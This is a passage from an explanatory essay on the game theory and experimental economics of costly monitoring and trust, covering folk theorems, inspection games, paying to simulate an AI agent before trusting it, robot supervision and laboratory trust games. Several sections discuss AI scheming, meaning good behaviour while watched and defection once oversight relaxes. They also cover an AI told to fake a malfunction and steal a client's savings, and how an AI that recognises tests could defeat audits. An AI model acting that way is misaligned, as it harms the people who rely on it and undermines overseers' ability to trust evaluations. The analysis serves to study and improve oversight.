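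The usual starting point is the *folk theorem* for repeated games, which is roughly that sufficiently patient players can sustain as an equilibrium any outcome that gives each player more than the others could force that player down to. Honest trade between the beekeeper and the olive grower qualifies, because it gives each 1 and neither can force the other below 0. The standard proofs assume that players see each other's moves for free.

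Ben-Porath and Kahneman (2002), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Costly Monitoring*, prove that the theorem still holds even when looking greatly reduces the truster's payoff, provided that players can make public announcements. They divide time into blocks of *K* rounds. In each block, the truster secretly picks a random round in which to look, and the agent secretly picks a random moment to depart from his usual move, so that she has something to find. When the block ends, the truster announces which round she checked and what she saw, and at the same time the agent announces when he departed and what he did. If she guessed instead of looking, or if he cheated more often than the scheme allows, the two announcements have at least a one-in-*K* chance of conflicting. Since nobody can tell which one is lying, a conflict leads to a punishment for both, severe enough to deter them even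 at those odds.

One example is a business partnership with the same payoffs as the honey and oil trade. If the partners can see only their joint output, which depends partly on luck, their combined payoff cannot exceed 1 a round in equilibrium, although they could produce 2 by both working. If each can pay to see what the other did, they can come as close to 2 as they like. To guarantee each partner 0.90 a round, the number of rounds in a block, *K*, must be larger than 10 × (12 + *k*), where *k* is the price of a check. At a price of 0.25, each block has to last at least 123 rounds. At a price of 10, which is ten times what a round of honest work is worth, the minimum is 221. A higher price therefore makes checks rarer but doesn't reduce cooperation, as long as the partners are patient enough to care about a punishment that may be far off.

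Players cannot always make announcements. Firms that discussed each other's prices, for example, might break antitrust law. Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2004), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Observation Costs*, show that players can do without announcements. In their scheme, everyone cheats with a small probability, so there is always something to discover. Now and then a public random event, such as the last digits of a stock index, is the signal for all the players to look at one another. One player, picked at random, then has to prove that she looked by basing her next move on what she saw. Another player acts as referee. He receives a free but unreliable hint about her move, and shows through his own next move whether she seems to have passed the test. The proof of the theorem needs those free hints, but it holds for any observation cost, although players must be more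 patient when the cost is higher.

Costly checks lead to constant defection in the imitation model but need not in these theorems, whose players can adjust how often they check. Han and colleagues' trusters check one round in four whatever the cost, and have only about 50 rounds to make up for it. In the equilibrium schemes, players space out their checks as far as the cost requires and value the future almost as much as the present. The theorems show what is possible for such players. It is hard to believe that two traders would settle on an examination with a referee by themselves, but people plausibly do check now and then after a good start.

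Even patient players cannot sustain cooperation if checking costs too much. *High frequency repeated games with costly monitoring* (Lehrer and Solan, 2018) studies players who interact so often that one check costs far more than any single round is worth, though little compared with the whole relationship. A player will pay for such a check only if her prospects improve afterwards, which is impossible if she already has the best prospects that any equilibrium could give her. She then does not look, and her partner, knowing this, does whatever is best for himself in that round, which in a Prisoner's Dilemma is always to defect. It follows from the paper's argument that neither player can average more than 0, so being able to pay for checks does not help sustain honest trade. The paper's examples of checks that take a fixed effort however short the period they cover include tax audits and weapons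 inspections.

### Whether opacity produces more trust

Han and colleagues hypothesize that people will check machines less than they check each other, and they leave this for experiments to test. Their model subtracts an amount from a player's payoff for checking, but it does not represent machines or opacity. The prediction therefore relies on the assumption that this amount is larger when the other player is more opaque.

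Even if one grants the assumption, the model supports only part of the prediction. Trust-based cooperation holds the population 38% of the time when checks are free, 43% at a price of 0.10, and 22% at a price of 0.50. As the price rises, trust-based cooperators account for a growing share of the time that cooperative strategies hold the population, from a little under half when checks are free to almost four fifths at 0.50. Over the same range, however, that total falls from 82% of the time to 28%. People who still deal with a hard-to-check agent would therefore check it less, but many others would stop dealing with it. The motorist's one-shot decision had the same two possible outcomes once checks became too expensive for her.

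Opacity can also make checks less accurate, which neither paper allows for. Suppose that the laboratory detects only half of the blended crates. An exploiter then cheats for about eight rounds instead of four, and his earnings against a trust-based cooperator rise from 0.21 to 0.36 a round. To catch him as quickly as before, she would have to test every second crate, which would reduce two trust-based cooperators' earnings from 0.93 to 0.87. If the agent were so opaque that the test detected only one blended crate in twenty, a lone exploiter would earn more than the trusters around him even if they tested every crate, so neither trust-based cooperation nor constant checking would keep exploiters out.

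Another difficulty is that opacity may affect only one side. Both papers give the two players the same checking cost, but Perret and colleagues suggest that AI agents might be able to check people at a lower cost than people can check them, and might predict when a person is about to start trusting. An agent that can easily check others but is hard to check would be well placed to play the exploiter's strategy. Perret and colleagues compare that strategy with what AI safety researchers call *scheming*, in which an AI system appears to share its developers' goals while they watch it closely and pursues other goals once they relax. On this reading, *k* is the cost of auditing the system. Han and colleagues recommend keeping that cost low by making an agent's activities visible to its users or to expert auditors. In their model, lowering the cost makes people who cooperate more likely to look,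 but it also leaves far more people willing to cooperate.

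## An AI agent whose code can be run in advance for a fee

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a trader could find out only what her partner had already done. If the agent is a computer program, a truster may be able to run a copy first and see what it will do. A company that expects customers to test its program can take those tests into account when deciding how honest to make it. The chance that the program behaves well therefore depends partly on how often people test it, unlike the mechanic's *q*, which is fixed.

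### Inspectors and the people they inspect

Game theorists have long studied a simpler version of this problem. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the subject to arms-control problems of the 1960s and surveys its later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

Suppose a factory can treat its waste at a cost of 10 or dump it in a river for nothing. If an inspector catches it dumping, it pays a fine of 100. Dumping does damage worth 200 if nobody interrupts it and 50 if an inspector does. Sending an inspector costs the environmental agency 3. Constant inspection would be wasted on a factory that always treated its waste, and no inspection would invite dumping, so in equilibrium both sides randomise, each at the rate that leaves the other indifferent:

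- The factory is indifferent when the expected fine equals the cost of treatment, so the agency inspects 10% of the time.
- The agency is indifferent when an inspection averts damage worth 3 on average. An inspection averts 150 if the factory is dumping, so the factory dumps 2% of the time.

Each side's rate depends on the other side's payoffs. If an inspection cost 1.50 instead of 3, the factory would dump half as often and the agency would still inspect 10% of the time. If the fine doubled, the agency would inspect half as often and the factory would dump as much as before.

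The mathematician Melvin Dresher's original game spreads the inspections over time. Suppose a customs launch can go out on only one of two nights, and a smuggler plans at most one crossing. He wins 1 if he gets across and loses 1 if the launch catches him, and customs gains whatever he loses. According to the formulas in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), the launch should go out on the first night with a probability of only one third, because a smuggler who sees it go out can cross safely on the second. The paper extends the game to repeated violations, such as a series of thefts of nuclear material. It shows that, under reasonable assumptions, the best inspection rate depends only on how many periods and inspections are left, so the inspector can follow it without knowing about the thefts she missed.

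An inspector can often do better by announcing her inspection rate in advance. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) assumes that she can do this. If the agency commits itself to inspecting 11% of the time, the factory does best to treat its waste every time. The agency then spends an average of 0.33 per period on inspections, compared with average losses of 4 in the equilibrium without an announcement. Like the publisher choosing a translator, the agency has to keep checking as promised even though it no longer expects to catch anyone.

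### Testing an AI before handing over the money

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies a truster who can pay to *simulate* the agent, or run it in advance to learn what it will do. In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings that earn no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. But Bobble may have instructed the AI to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000.

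Bobble then shares part of the AI's source code, so that Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of its working environment. She trusts the AI if it cooperates in the test and walks away if it defects. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars with Alice's first, are:

| Alice's choice | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Walk away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Trust without a test | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
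| Test, then decide | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the test, Alice makes no deal. She gains from trusting the AI only if it defects less than 20% of the time, but once she trusts it, Bobble makes six times as much from defecting as from cooperating.

With the test available, let *d* be the probability that Bobble instructs the AI to defect. Alice expects to gain 25 − 125*d* if she trusts without testing and 25(1 − *d*) − 7 if she tests. These are equal when 100*d* = 7, so *d* is 7%. Bobble earns 25 by cooperating, whether or not Alice tests. Defecting earns Bobble 150 if Alice trusts without testing and nothing if she tests, so Alice tests with probability 5/6, which makes Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting. On average, Alice gains 25 − 125 × 0.07 = 16.25, or $16,250, and Bobble gains $25,000.

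The AI steals Alice's savings only when it is set to defect and she has skipped the test, which happens in about 1.2% of deals. On average, she spends $5,833 on tests and loses $1,167 to theft.

Alice tests more than three times as often as the trusting traders in the repeated game. She and Bobble deal only once, so if a test exposes Bobble as a defector, it loses the $25,000 it would have earned honestly but no future trade. If a court also fined Bobble $100,000 each time a test exposed it, Alice would need to test only half the time. As with the polluting factory, a bigger fine would reduce checking without changing the rate of cheating.

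### Cheaper tests and the $20,000 limit

In this equilibrium, Alice tests equally often whatever the price of a test, because her testing rate has to keep Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and the price does not affect Bobble's payoffs. Bobble defects less often as tests become cheaper, because Bobble's defection rate has to keep Alice indifferent between testing and not testing.

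| Price of a test | AI defects | Alice tests | Alice's average gain | Bobble's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 83% | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 83% | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 83% | $6,250 | $25,000 |
| $19,000 | 19% | 83% | $1,250 | $25,000 |
| $25,000 | at least 20% | never | 0 | 0 |

If *k* is the price in thousands of dollars, Alice gains 25 − 1.25*k*, which reaches zero at *k* = 20. Above that price, a test is worth buying only if the AI defects more than 20% of the time, and at that rate she would rather keep her money in the bank. The one-shot rule for the motorist gives the same limit, since *GL*/(*G* + *L*) is 20 when the possible gain *G* is 25 and the possible loss *L* is 100.

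Bobble therefore has a strong reason to bring the price of a test below $20,000, but no reason to go lower, since Alice would get the whole benefit. The favoured-agent rule could reward a candidate for being expensive to check because the publisher was going to hire somebody anyway, whereas Alice won't hire Bobble unless the test is cheap enough.

Cheap tests make cooperation possible but do not guarantee it. In a second equilibrium, Bobble's AI nearly always defects and Alice walks away without testing. At a price of $7,000, she won't buy a test if she thinks the AI defects at least 72% of the time, and at $1,000 the figure is 96%. When Alice walks away, Bobble earns nothing whether its AI cooperates or defects, so it has no reason to change. This equilibrium exists at any price above zero, so a company in Bobble's position also has to persuade customers that its AI is worth paying to test.

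### When tests help and when they hurt

At a defection rate of 7%, a test saves Alice an average of 0.07 × $100,000 = $7,000, which is also its price. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in all their simulation games, the value of information equals the price of the test whenever the truster tests sometimes but not always. The two could differ for the motorist, but here Bobble's choice of defection rate makes them equal. If both sides were in equilibrium, an outsider who knew the price and the stakes could therefore estimate the defection rate of such AIs without testing any.

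Tests help both sides when lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation. Kovařík and colleagues call this case a *generalised trust game* and define it as one where both sides would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game if the agent could publicly commit to one action before the truster moved. They prove that if tests are cheap enough, every such game, except some with tied payoffs, has an equilibrium with testing that is better for both sides.

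In other games, tests can harm both sides. In one of their examples, two people could found a company that would earn each 100. One of them would then keep her share in an account with a four-letter password. Her partner wouldn't risk prison by guessing among nearly 457,000 possible passwords, so they would found the company. But if he could cheaply simulate her choice of password, he would steal the money. She would foresee this and refuse to join him, so neither would earn anything.

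Being able to test can also hurt the truster alone. In another of the paper's games, the truster gets 2 and the agent 1 in the equilibrium without tests. Free tests create a second equilibrium in which the truster gets 1 and the agent 2. An agent that expects a test can commit to the action it prefers, and a truster who expects this does best to give way. In a *zero-sum* game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, tests can only help the truster and hurt the agent. In some games, both sides are best off when tests are neither free nor too expensive to use.

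Kovařík and colleagues prove that determining whether tests will benefit both sides is co-NP-hard. This means, roughly, that every known method takes impractically long on large games in the worst case, and that a quick general method is unlikely to exist. Finding all the equilibria is easy, however, when tests are cheap and no two outcomes give a player the same payoff. Kovařík and colleagues recommend working out the effects of tests before introducing them in a new setting.

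### An AI that can toss a coin

In the 2023 game, a test shows Alice exactly what the AI will do, even if the AI decides at random. But if the AI has a source of randomness that she can't predict, she can at best learn the odds from a test. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that this makes testing useless in the basic trust game.

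This version has slightly different payoffs. Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob, whose robot will invest it. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each make $20,000. If it defects, Bob keeps her $100,000. A test costs $2,000. If the test revealed the robot's exact action, Bob would set the robot to defect 2% of the time and Alice would test 80% of the time. On average, Alice would gain $17,600 and Bob $20,000.

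Now suppose the test reveals only the probability that the robot will cooperate. Once Alice has paid for the test, the $2,000 is gone whatever she does, so she should trust any robot that cooperates at least 100/120 of the time, about 83.3%. Bob has no reason to send her a more honest one, because he makes $33,300 on average if she trusts a robot that cooperates 83.3% of the time, and only $20,000 if she trusts one that always cooperates. Alice then breaks even on the loan but loses the price of the test. A robot that cooperated 85% of the time would let her recover that too, but Bob knows she would settle for 83.3%. She therefore never tests. Bob's robot would always defect if she trusted it, so she doesn't make the loan. Kovařík and colleagues prove that tests of this kind cannot help in any game where the robot sees the truster's move before it acts.

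Testing becomes useful again if Alice can also trust the robot partially and the robot can't tell whether she has. In the example, she secretly registers her business where taxes are higher but banks are more secure. She and Bob then make only $10,000 each if the robot cooperates, but the robot can take only $25,000 if it defects. If a test shows that the robot cooperates less than 88.2% of the time, partial trust is better for her than full trust. Bob makes much more when she trusts his robot fully, so he has a reason to keep it at 88.2%. At that rate she expects to make $5,900 after a test, which more than covers the test's price.

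When the test costs $2,000, the equilibrium has Bob sending the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects the other 8%. Alice tests about 31% of the time and otherwise trusts partially without testing. On average, she gains about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200, while both would get nothing if no test were available. Alice would gain much more from an exact test, and this equilibrium breaks down when the price exceeds about $4,800.

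In the model, Alice pays for a single test and learns the exact odds that the robot will cooperate. If she had to estimate those odds by running the robot repeatedly, she would face the same problem as the regulator with a driverless car. She would need about 540 runs to tell a robot that cooperates 88.2% of the time from one that cooperates 83.3% of the time, with a 5% chance of error either way. In practice, the price of a useful test would therefore depend on how much each run costs.

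Hiding the outcome of a random choice can also be useful. Kovařík and colleagues show that when an agent needs some privacy to cooperate, a test that reveals only the odds of each choice can be better for both sides than one that reveals the choice itself. The founder with the bank account could safely let her partner test her if he learned only that she picks her password at random.

### How long to watch a robot

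Alice tests an AI once, before a single deal. Someone who supervises a robot at work can instead watch it for part of the day and do something else for the rest. *Inference of Human's Observation Strategy for Monitoring Robot's Behavior* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2019) works out how little the supervisor can watch and still keep the robot safe. The journal version, *A Game-Theoretic Model of Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, appeared in 2025.

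Their robot has to bring an employee a coffee and a parcel. It can make two trips down a long corridor, which everyone considers safe, or carry both on one tray, which some supervisors would forbid because the coffee might spill on the parcel. The robot serves several supervisors, does not know exactly what each of them will accept, and prefers the plan that takes less effort if it can get away with it, though it isn't malicious. A supervisor can read its plan before it starts, watch it work, or do neither.

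By the paper's estimates, the two trips cost the robot 17.80 in planning and movement, and the single trip costs 13.54. If a supervisor who objects to the single trip stops the robot on the way, its cost rises by 13. If she watches a share *p* of the time, the robot is better off making two trips when

13.54 + 13*p* > 17.80

which means that *p* has to exceed about 0.33. In an hour, she would have to watch for just under 20 minutes. Zahedi and colleagues call the dividing line between enough watching and too little the *trust boundary*. They reject the usual equilibrium, in which both sides randomise, because a supervisor who answers for safety can't accept a robot that sometimes takes the risky option. Their solution resembles Maschler's, with a supervisor who fixes her rate of checking in advance and a robot that adapts to it.

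Reading the plans instead would lower her average loss from 2.62 to 0.40. She would have to read about 43% of them, because the robot loses less when she rejects a plan than when she stops it halfway. But in the model she loses only 0.95 by reading a safe plan, compared with 8 by watching the robot carry it out.

The calculation probably understates how often the supervisor needs to watch the robot. It uses the penalty the robot faces if she objects to the single trip, but in the model the robot doesn't know whether she does. If it thinks there is an even chance she won't mind, the expected penalty is half as large, and she has to watch it about 66% of the time.

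Zahedi and colleagues tested people's own judgment by having 32 engineering students divide an hour between watching the robot and grading exam papers for money. Each student saw the payoffs and had five attempts. On the first attempt, five students came close to the optimal 20 minutes of watching. Another 18 watched for longer than necessary to be safe, and nine watched too little and lost out when the robot took the risky option. The students gave up the most extreme choices after a few attempts, but their final choices still differed significantly from the optimum.

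In a second study, 26 students watched a simulated robot over seven rounds and could stop watching at any time to earn points by labelling images. The safe plan had 29 steps, and the experimenters told half of the students that watching at least ten steps would keep the robot safe. These students stayed closer to ten steps than the others did, and in the last round their choices did not differ significantly from the optimum. With only 13 people in the group, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

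The studies show that people struggle to work out how much to watch a robot and will largely follow good advice about it. They do not test whether the advice would work on a real robot, because the experimenters programmed theirs to respond to watching as the model predicts. The students also had little to lose. In the second study, a negative score did not reduce the basic payment of $5. *To Monitor Or Not* (Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati, 2019), an earlier account of the first study, acknowledges that its playful setting may have encouraged risks that people would avoid if their money or reputation were at stake.

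### An agent that recognises a test

The robot in this model has to choose its plan before it knows whether the supervisor will watch, and it cannot switch later. If it could see her leave, it could make two trips for as long as she watched and a single trip after that. Zahedi and colleagues leave for future work the case of a robot that behaves well until its supervisor stops watching and then takes advantage of her when the stakes are high, much as the exploiters did in the repeated game.

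Alice's test depends on the same kind of assumption. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the AI either never learns it is being tested or cannot act on that knowledge. They expect this to become harder to ensure as AI agents grow more capable and work in more complicated situations. They also point out that the owner might supply fake source code or change the code after sharing it.

In the 2023 game, Alice can tolerate a defecting AI that recognises up to one test in six, assuming that it cooperates during the tests it recognises and never mistakes a real deal for a test. If it recognises 10% of tests, Alice has to test about 93% of the time instead of 83%, and her average gain falls from $16,250 to about $15,300. If it recognises one in six, she has to test every time, but she still gains $14,500. If it recognises more than that, it gets past her more than one time in six even when she always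 tests. Defecting then earns more on average than the $25,000 from honest work, because each success brings in $150,000. Bobble would therefore always defect, and Alice would walk away. A small improvement in the AI's ability to spot tests could thus end a profitable arrangement. A cheaper test would not restore cooperation, because the price does not affect Bobble's choice.

AI researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use *evaluation awareness*. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked language models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where guessing scores 0.50 and perfect sorting scores 1. A score of 0.83 means that, given a random test and a random real case, the model would rate the test as more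 likely to be a test 83% of the time.

That score does not translate directly into a share of tests recognised, because a model that suspects tests more readily will also be wrong about more real cases. But a model with that much skill could probably recognise one test in six while rarely mistaking real work for a test. The models in the experiment were also asked to look for tests, whereas an AI managing somebody's savings would have to suspect a test without prompting and then change its behaviour because of it. The result therefore shows that models have the necessary skill, but not that they would use it against a customer like Alice.

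## Laboratory trust games in which people pay to inspect

Game theorists worked out how often the olive grower, Alice and the robot's supervisor should check, given that each had to give something up to do it. Experimental economists have charged real people money to check. In their experiments, people check a stranger closely at first and then less and less, much as the trust-based traders did, and some of the strangers take advantage of this.

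### The trust game and what it leaves out

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced the standard experiment in 1995. An *investor*, the truster, receives some money and can send any part of it to an anonymous *trustee*, the agent. The experimenter triples whatever she sends, and the trustee returns as much or as little as he likes. *Neural representations of honesty predict future trust behavior* uses a typical version in which the investor starts with 10 units. If she sends all 10 and the trustee returns half of the 30 he receives, each ends up with 15, but if he returns nothing, she ends up with nothing.

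Economists usually treat the amount sent as a measure of trust, but it also depends on the investor's other preferences. She may enjoy a gamble, or be happy to turn 10 units of her own into 30 for somebody else. A cautious investor might keep her 10 units even though she thinks the trustee has an 80% chance of returning half of the 30, which would give her 12 on average. Sending money is also the cooperative move in this game, so the amount sent cannot distinguish trust from cooperation, as Perret and colleagues complain.

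The philosopher Jon Elster held that trusting someone means deciding to deal with them and then deciding not to monitor them. The standard trust game includes only the first decision, so the economists Timo Goeschl and Johannes Jarke added the second by letting investors choose whether to find out what the trustee had done.

### Five tokens for a look

Goeschl and Jarke (2014), in *Trust, but verify?*, put 152 Heidelberg students into 76 pairs, each of which played 12 rounds. If the investor chose not to trust in a round, both players got 15 tokens, each worth three cents. If she trusted, the trustee could reward her, which gave her 30 tokens and him 25, or cheat, which left her 5 and gave him 50. Under the one-shot rule, an investor who cares only about money should trust whenever she thinks the chance of a reward is above 0.40.

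Some investors learned automatically what the trustee had done. Others had to ask, either for free or for 5 tokens, a third of what an investor gained from a rewarded round. The trustees knew that investors could find out but never learned whether they did.

| | Investor always sees | Looking is free | Looking costs 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 18 | 28 | 30 |
| Rounds in which the investor trusted | 64% | 69% | 71% |
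| Trusting rounds in which she looked | – | 100% | 47% |
| Pair's earnings per round, after inspection costs | 46.0 | 47.3 | 46.0 |

Contrary to their prediction, Goeschl and Jarke found no drop in trust when investors had to pay to inspect, although with so few pairs they could have missed a moderate effect. Having to ask to inspect made no difference either, since investors who could inspect for free did so all 233 times they trusted. Those who had to pay inspected about four times per game on average.

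The published article *Trust, but verify?* (Goeschl and Jarke, 2017) covers five conditions, including a low and a high price for inspection and one in which investors could never learn the outcome. Trust and joint earnings did not differ significantly across the conditions. When investors had to pay to inspect, most acts of trust were blind, meaning the investor never learned the outcome. Even when inspection was impossible, the pairs achieved almost half of the possible gains.

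However, joint earnings are a poor measure of how the investors fared. Cheating moves 25 tokens from the investor to the trustee, so the pair's total is 55 whether or not the trustee cheats. In the 2014 experiment, investors who had to pay to inspect ended up with about 20 tokens a round, compared with about 22 in the other two groups.

*On the Economics of Transparency and Cooperation* (Jarke, 2013) reports a related experiment in which participants could pay to punish players in somebody else's Prisoner's Dilemma, and could first find out whether a player had cooperated. When this information was free, 68% got it and punished accordingly. When it cost 5 or 10 tokens, only 17% did. The share who punished without looking rose from 5% when the information was free to 21% at 5 tokens and 26% at 10. These participants had no money at stake in the other players' game, so they had less reason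 to look than an investor has. But the result suggests that the step from free to 5 tokens matters much more than the step from 5 to 10.

### Why investors stopped looking

Most investors who had to pay to inspect did so in the first round. From the sixth round on, most of those who trusted did not inspect. Almost half of the investors followed roughly the same routine. They inspected until the trustee had rewarded them once or twice, then trusted him with only an occasional inspection, and stopped investing if they caught him cheating.

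This is close to the trust-based strategy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, though the students needed fewer good rounds before trusting a partner than the three in the standard model. They also punished cheating more sensibly than the model's players, who keep paying to check a partner they have already caught.

Inspections would become less frequent over a 12-round game even if no investor ever changed her opinion of the trustee. An investor inspects after she has risked her tokens, so the result can help her only in later rounds. Suppose she thinks that a trustee either always rewards trust or always cheats. Catching a cheat saves her 10 tokens in every remaining round, because she can take the safe 15 instead of 5. If she has only one chance to inspect, paying 5 tokens for it is worthwhile in the first round when she puts the chance of a cheat above about 5%. That threshold rises to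 about 8% in the sixth round and 50% in the eleventh, and an inspection in the last round is worth nothing to her.

The individual records suggest that trust also played a part. Investors inspected less over time only if they had seen the trustee behave well early on, and the more confident they said they were in him, the more often they trusted without looking. In a follow-up experiment, investors met a new trustee every two rounds, which left little time to build a record, and they paid to look in 72% of the rounds in which they trusted. After paying for inspections, they averaged 14.9 tokens a round, slightly less than the 15 they would have earned by never trusting anyone.

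Temperament also mattered. One investor trusted blindly in all 12 rounds, while another looked nearly every time, even after she became very confident. Investors who described themselves as quick to take revenge tended to look more and trust blindly less. Across all the groups, investors who liked taking risks trusted more, so although a paid check separates trust from cooperation better than the original game does, it does not fully separate trust from a taste for risk.

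### What trustees did when nobody was looking

Investors who had to pay to inspect received 47% of the pair's earnings in the first six rounds and 39% in the last six. Their share fell to 27% in the eleventh round. In the other two groups, investors received about 45% over the last six rounds. Goeschl and Jarke conclude that a significant number of trustees took advantage of the lack of inspections to cheat late in the game.

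The payoffs explain why they waited. Suppose an investor trusts the trustee until she catches him cheating, then never trusts him again. If she always looks, a trustee who cares only about money earns the most by staying honest until the final round. If she looks half the time, he should cheat in the last two rounds, and if she looks one time in five, he should cheat in the last six. Rare inspections thus make cheating profitable in more rounds and make her less likely to discover it.

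The trustees largely understood this and expected inspections to become rarer. Those who cheated put the chance of an inspection at 47% on average, compared with 68% among those who rewarded trust. The investors did not expect the trustees to respond this way, and their stated confidence in them was about the same whether or not inspection was free. In the final round, the 11 investors in the paying group who still trusted were significantly more confident than the eight who still trusted in the group that could inspect for free. These groups are tiny, but the difference makes sense because an investor who does not inspect sees no bad news that could discourage her.

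*How Monitoring Influences Trust* reports a similar mistake in repeated trust games where the trustees sometimes knew in advance whether the investor would monitor them. Trustees behaved well when they expected monitoring and exploited the investor when they knew there would be none. Like the employer in the example based on James's model, investors had learned how people behave when watched, but they took the good behaviour as a sign of good character and then trusted the wrong people when they could no longer monitor them.

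### Buying a stranger's record

A truster can also investigate an agent before relying on him. Ma, Sanfey and Ma (2020), in *The social cost of gathering information for trust decisions*, gave 37 participants €6 in each of 240 trials. A participant could keep the money or invest it, in which case the experimenters quadrupled it. The trustee would then either split the €24 evenly or keep it all. Before deciding, the participant could turn over up to 25 tiles, each showing whether this trustee had rewarded or cheated an earlier investor. The tiles were free in half of the trials and cost 5 cents each in the other half.

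The trustees were really computer programs, each with a fixed 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% chance of rewarding trust. For a risk-neutral investor who knows this and considers the six rates equally likely, one tile is worth €1.40, three tiles together are worth €1.53, and knowing the trustee's exact rate would be worth €1.80. She should therefore almost always buy a tile, but rarely more than a few.

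As expected, participants turned over fewer tiles when they had to pay. They turned over more when the results were mixed. Ma and colleagues compared several models of how participants decided when to stop. In the two optimal models, an investor works out whether another tile is worth its cost, allowing for all the tiles she might turn over later. In the model that fitted best, she stops when her uncertainty about the trustee's rate, measured as the standard deviation of her belief about it, falls below a level she can tolerate.

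For example, an investor who starts with no idea of the rate and tolerates a standard deviation of 0.15 will stop after four tiles of the same colour, but will need nine if the colours alternate. This rule is much easier to follow than the optimal one, but it ignores the size of the investment. An investor with €600 at stake would buy no more tiles than one with €6 unless she became less tolerant of uncertainty. Ma and colleagues estimated that the rule described about 60% of the participants, and 53% in a second study of 75 people. It describes participants better than the optimal models do, though a substantial minority may have been doing something closer to the full calculation.

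Participants also stopped inspecting sooner when a trustee looked bad. They turned over more tiles for a trustee who rewarded trust 80% of the time than for one who did so 20% of the time, even though the two records are equally mixed. A good trustee whose first few tiles are bad may therefore lose the investment before participants see the rest of his record.

In some trials, participants believed that the trustee would learn how many tiles they had turned over before he decided whether to split the money. When tiles were free, participants turned over fewer in these trials than when they could look in secret. When tiles cost money, the effect was small in the first study and not significant in the second. Most participants who expected the trustee to react thought that more checking would make him less likely to reward them. Neither the price nor the trustee's knowledge changed how often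 people invested, so, as in Heidelberg, they gathered less information but trusted just as much.

### When a check gives offence

These participants acted as though checking might make the trustee treat them worse. An investor receives €12 if the trustee rewards her and nothing if he cheats, so if a tile made him even one percentage point less likely to reward her, she would lose 12 cents on average, which is more than the 5 cents. But because the trustees were programs, the study cannot show whether people behave worse towards someone who has checked up on them.

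The best-known evidence that control can make people give less comes from *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld. In their experiment, a principal could force an agent to hand over at least a minimum amount, and many agents who faced such a minimum gave less than they would have given freely. A forced minimum is not an inspection, but inspections may have a similar effect for the same reason. Goeschl and Jarke write that an agent may take monitoring as a sign of distrust and feel that the insult justifies cheating. They kept inspections secret from the trustees partly to avoid such reactions.

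Other experiments suggest that monitoring usually improves conduct on balance. Goeschl and Jarke describe a 2008 study by David Dickinson and Marie-Claire Villeval in which agents worked harder the more closely their principals monitored them, though resentment offset some of this gain when the same two people kept working together. In a call-centre field experiment that Daniel Nagin and colleagues published in 2002, the main response to less frequent audits was to cheat more, but a significant share of employees did not. Monitoring did not improve these employees' conduct, and it could do harm if it offended them.

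A truster can count the offence as part of *k*. Suppose that a check costs the motorist 20, and that a competent mechanic who resents it botches one job in 50 that he would otherwise have done well. Each botched job costs her 500, the lost gain of 100 plus the loss of 400, so the resentment adds 10 to the cost of checking a competent mechanic. Checking is then her best choice when *q* is between 0.22 and 0.93, instead of between 0.20 and 0.95. If the check makes him more careful instead, the range widens. Unlike the fee for a second opinion, the cost of resentment arises only if he finds out about the check.

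A machine that produces the same work whether or not anyone checks it adds nothing to *k* in this way. An AI system might still behave better or worse when its input reveals that someone is checking, even if it takes no offence. A supplier may also resent an audit of its software, and colleagues may judge the person who insists on one.

There is some evidence that people judge others for checking before they act. *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* reports five experiments, each with 1,306 pairs. One player could pay to help a victim or punish a cheat, and a second player then decided how much money to entrust to her. In some of the experiments, the second player could see whether she had first checked what helping or punishing would cost her. Helping without checking made her seem more trustworthy, but punishing without checking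 did not. Because players checked their own costs rather than somebody else's record, the experiments only indirectly support the idea that onlookers will think less of a person who audits a machine.

The participants in Ma and colleagues' study thought they were dealing with people, but they were dealing with programs. Repeating the study and telling half the participants the truth would be a simple way to test whether people check a machine more freely because they don't expect to offend it.

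### Honest trustees and able ones

Every trustee in Heidelberg was able to reward the investor, and the only doubt was whether he would. The late cheating depended on this, because an agent may become less honest when the truster stops looking but does not become less skilled. Reducing checks after a good start should therefore be safer when the doubt is about competence, if the work stays the same. But one or two good rounds are weak evidence of skill, since an agent who fails 30% of the time still has a 49% chance of succeeding twice in a row.

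The finding that blind trust did not reduce the pairs' joint earnings is also unlikely to hold for competence. A dishonest trustee gained exactly what the investor lost. But when a mechanic botches a repair through lack of skill, the motorist loses and nobody gains, so trusting without checking could reduce joint earnings even if people trusted as often as before.

Ma and colleagues' experiment comes closer to a test of competence. Each program rewarded trust at a fixed rate whatever the investor did, so its record is mathematically the same as that of a machine whose failure rate *f* is 1 minus the reward rate. But the participants thought they were judging honesty, and may have counted a betrayal more heavily than a mistake. Ma and colleagues note that people generally consider bad behaviour more revealing of someone's morals than good behaviour.

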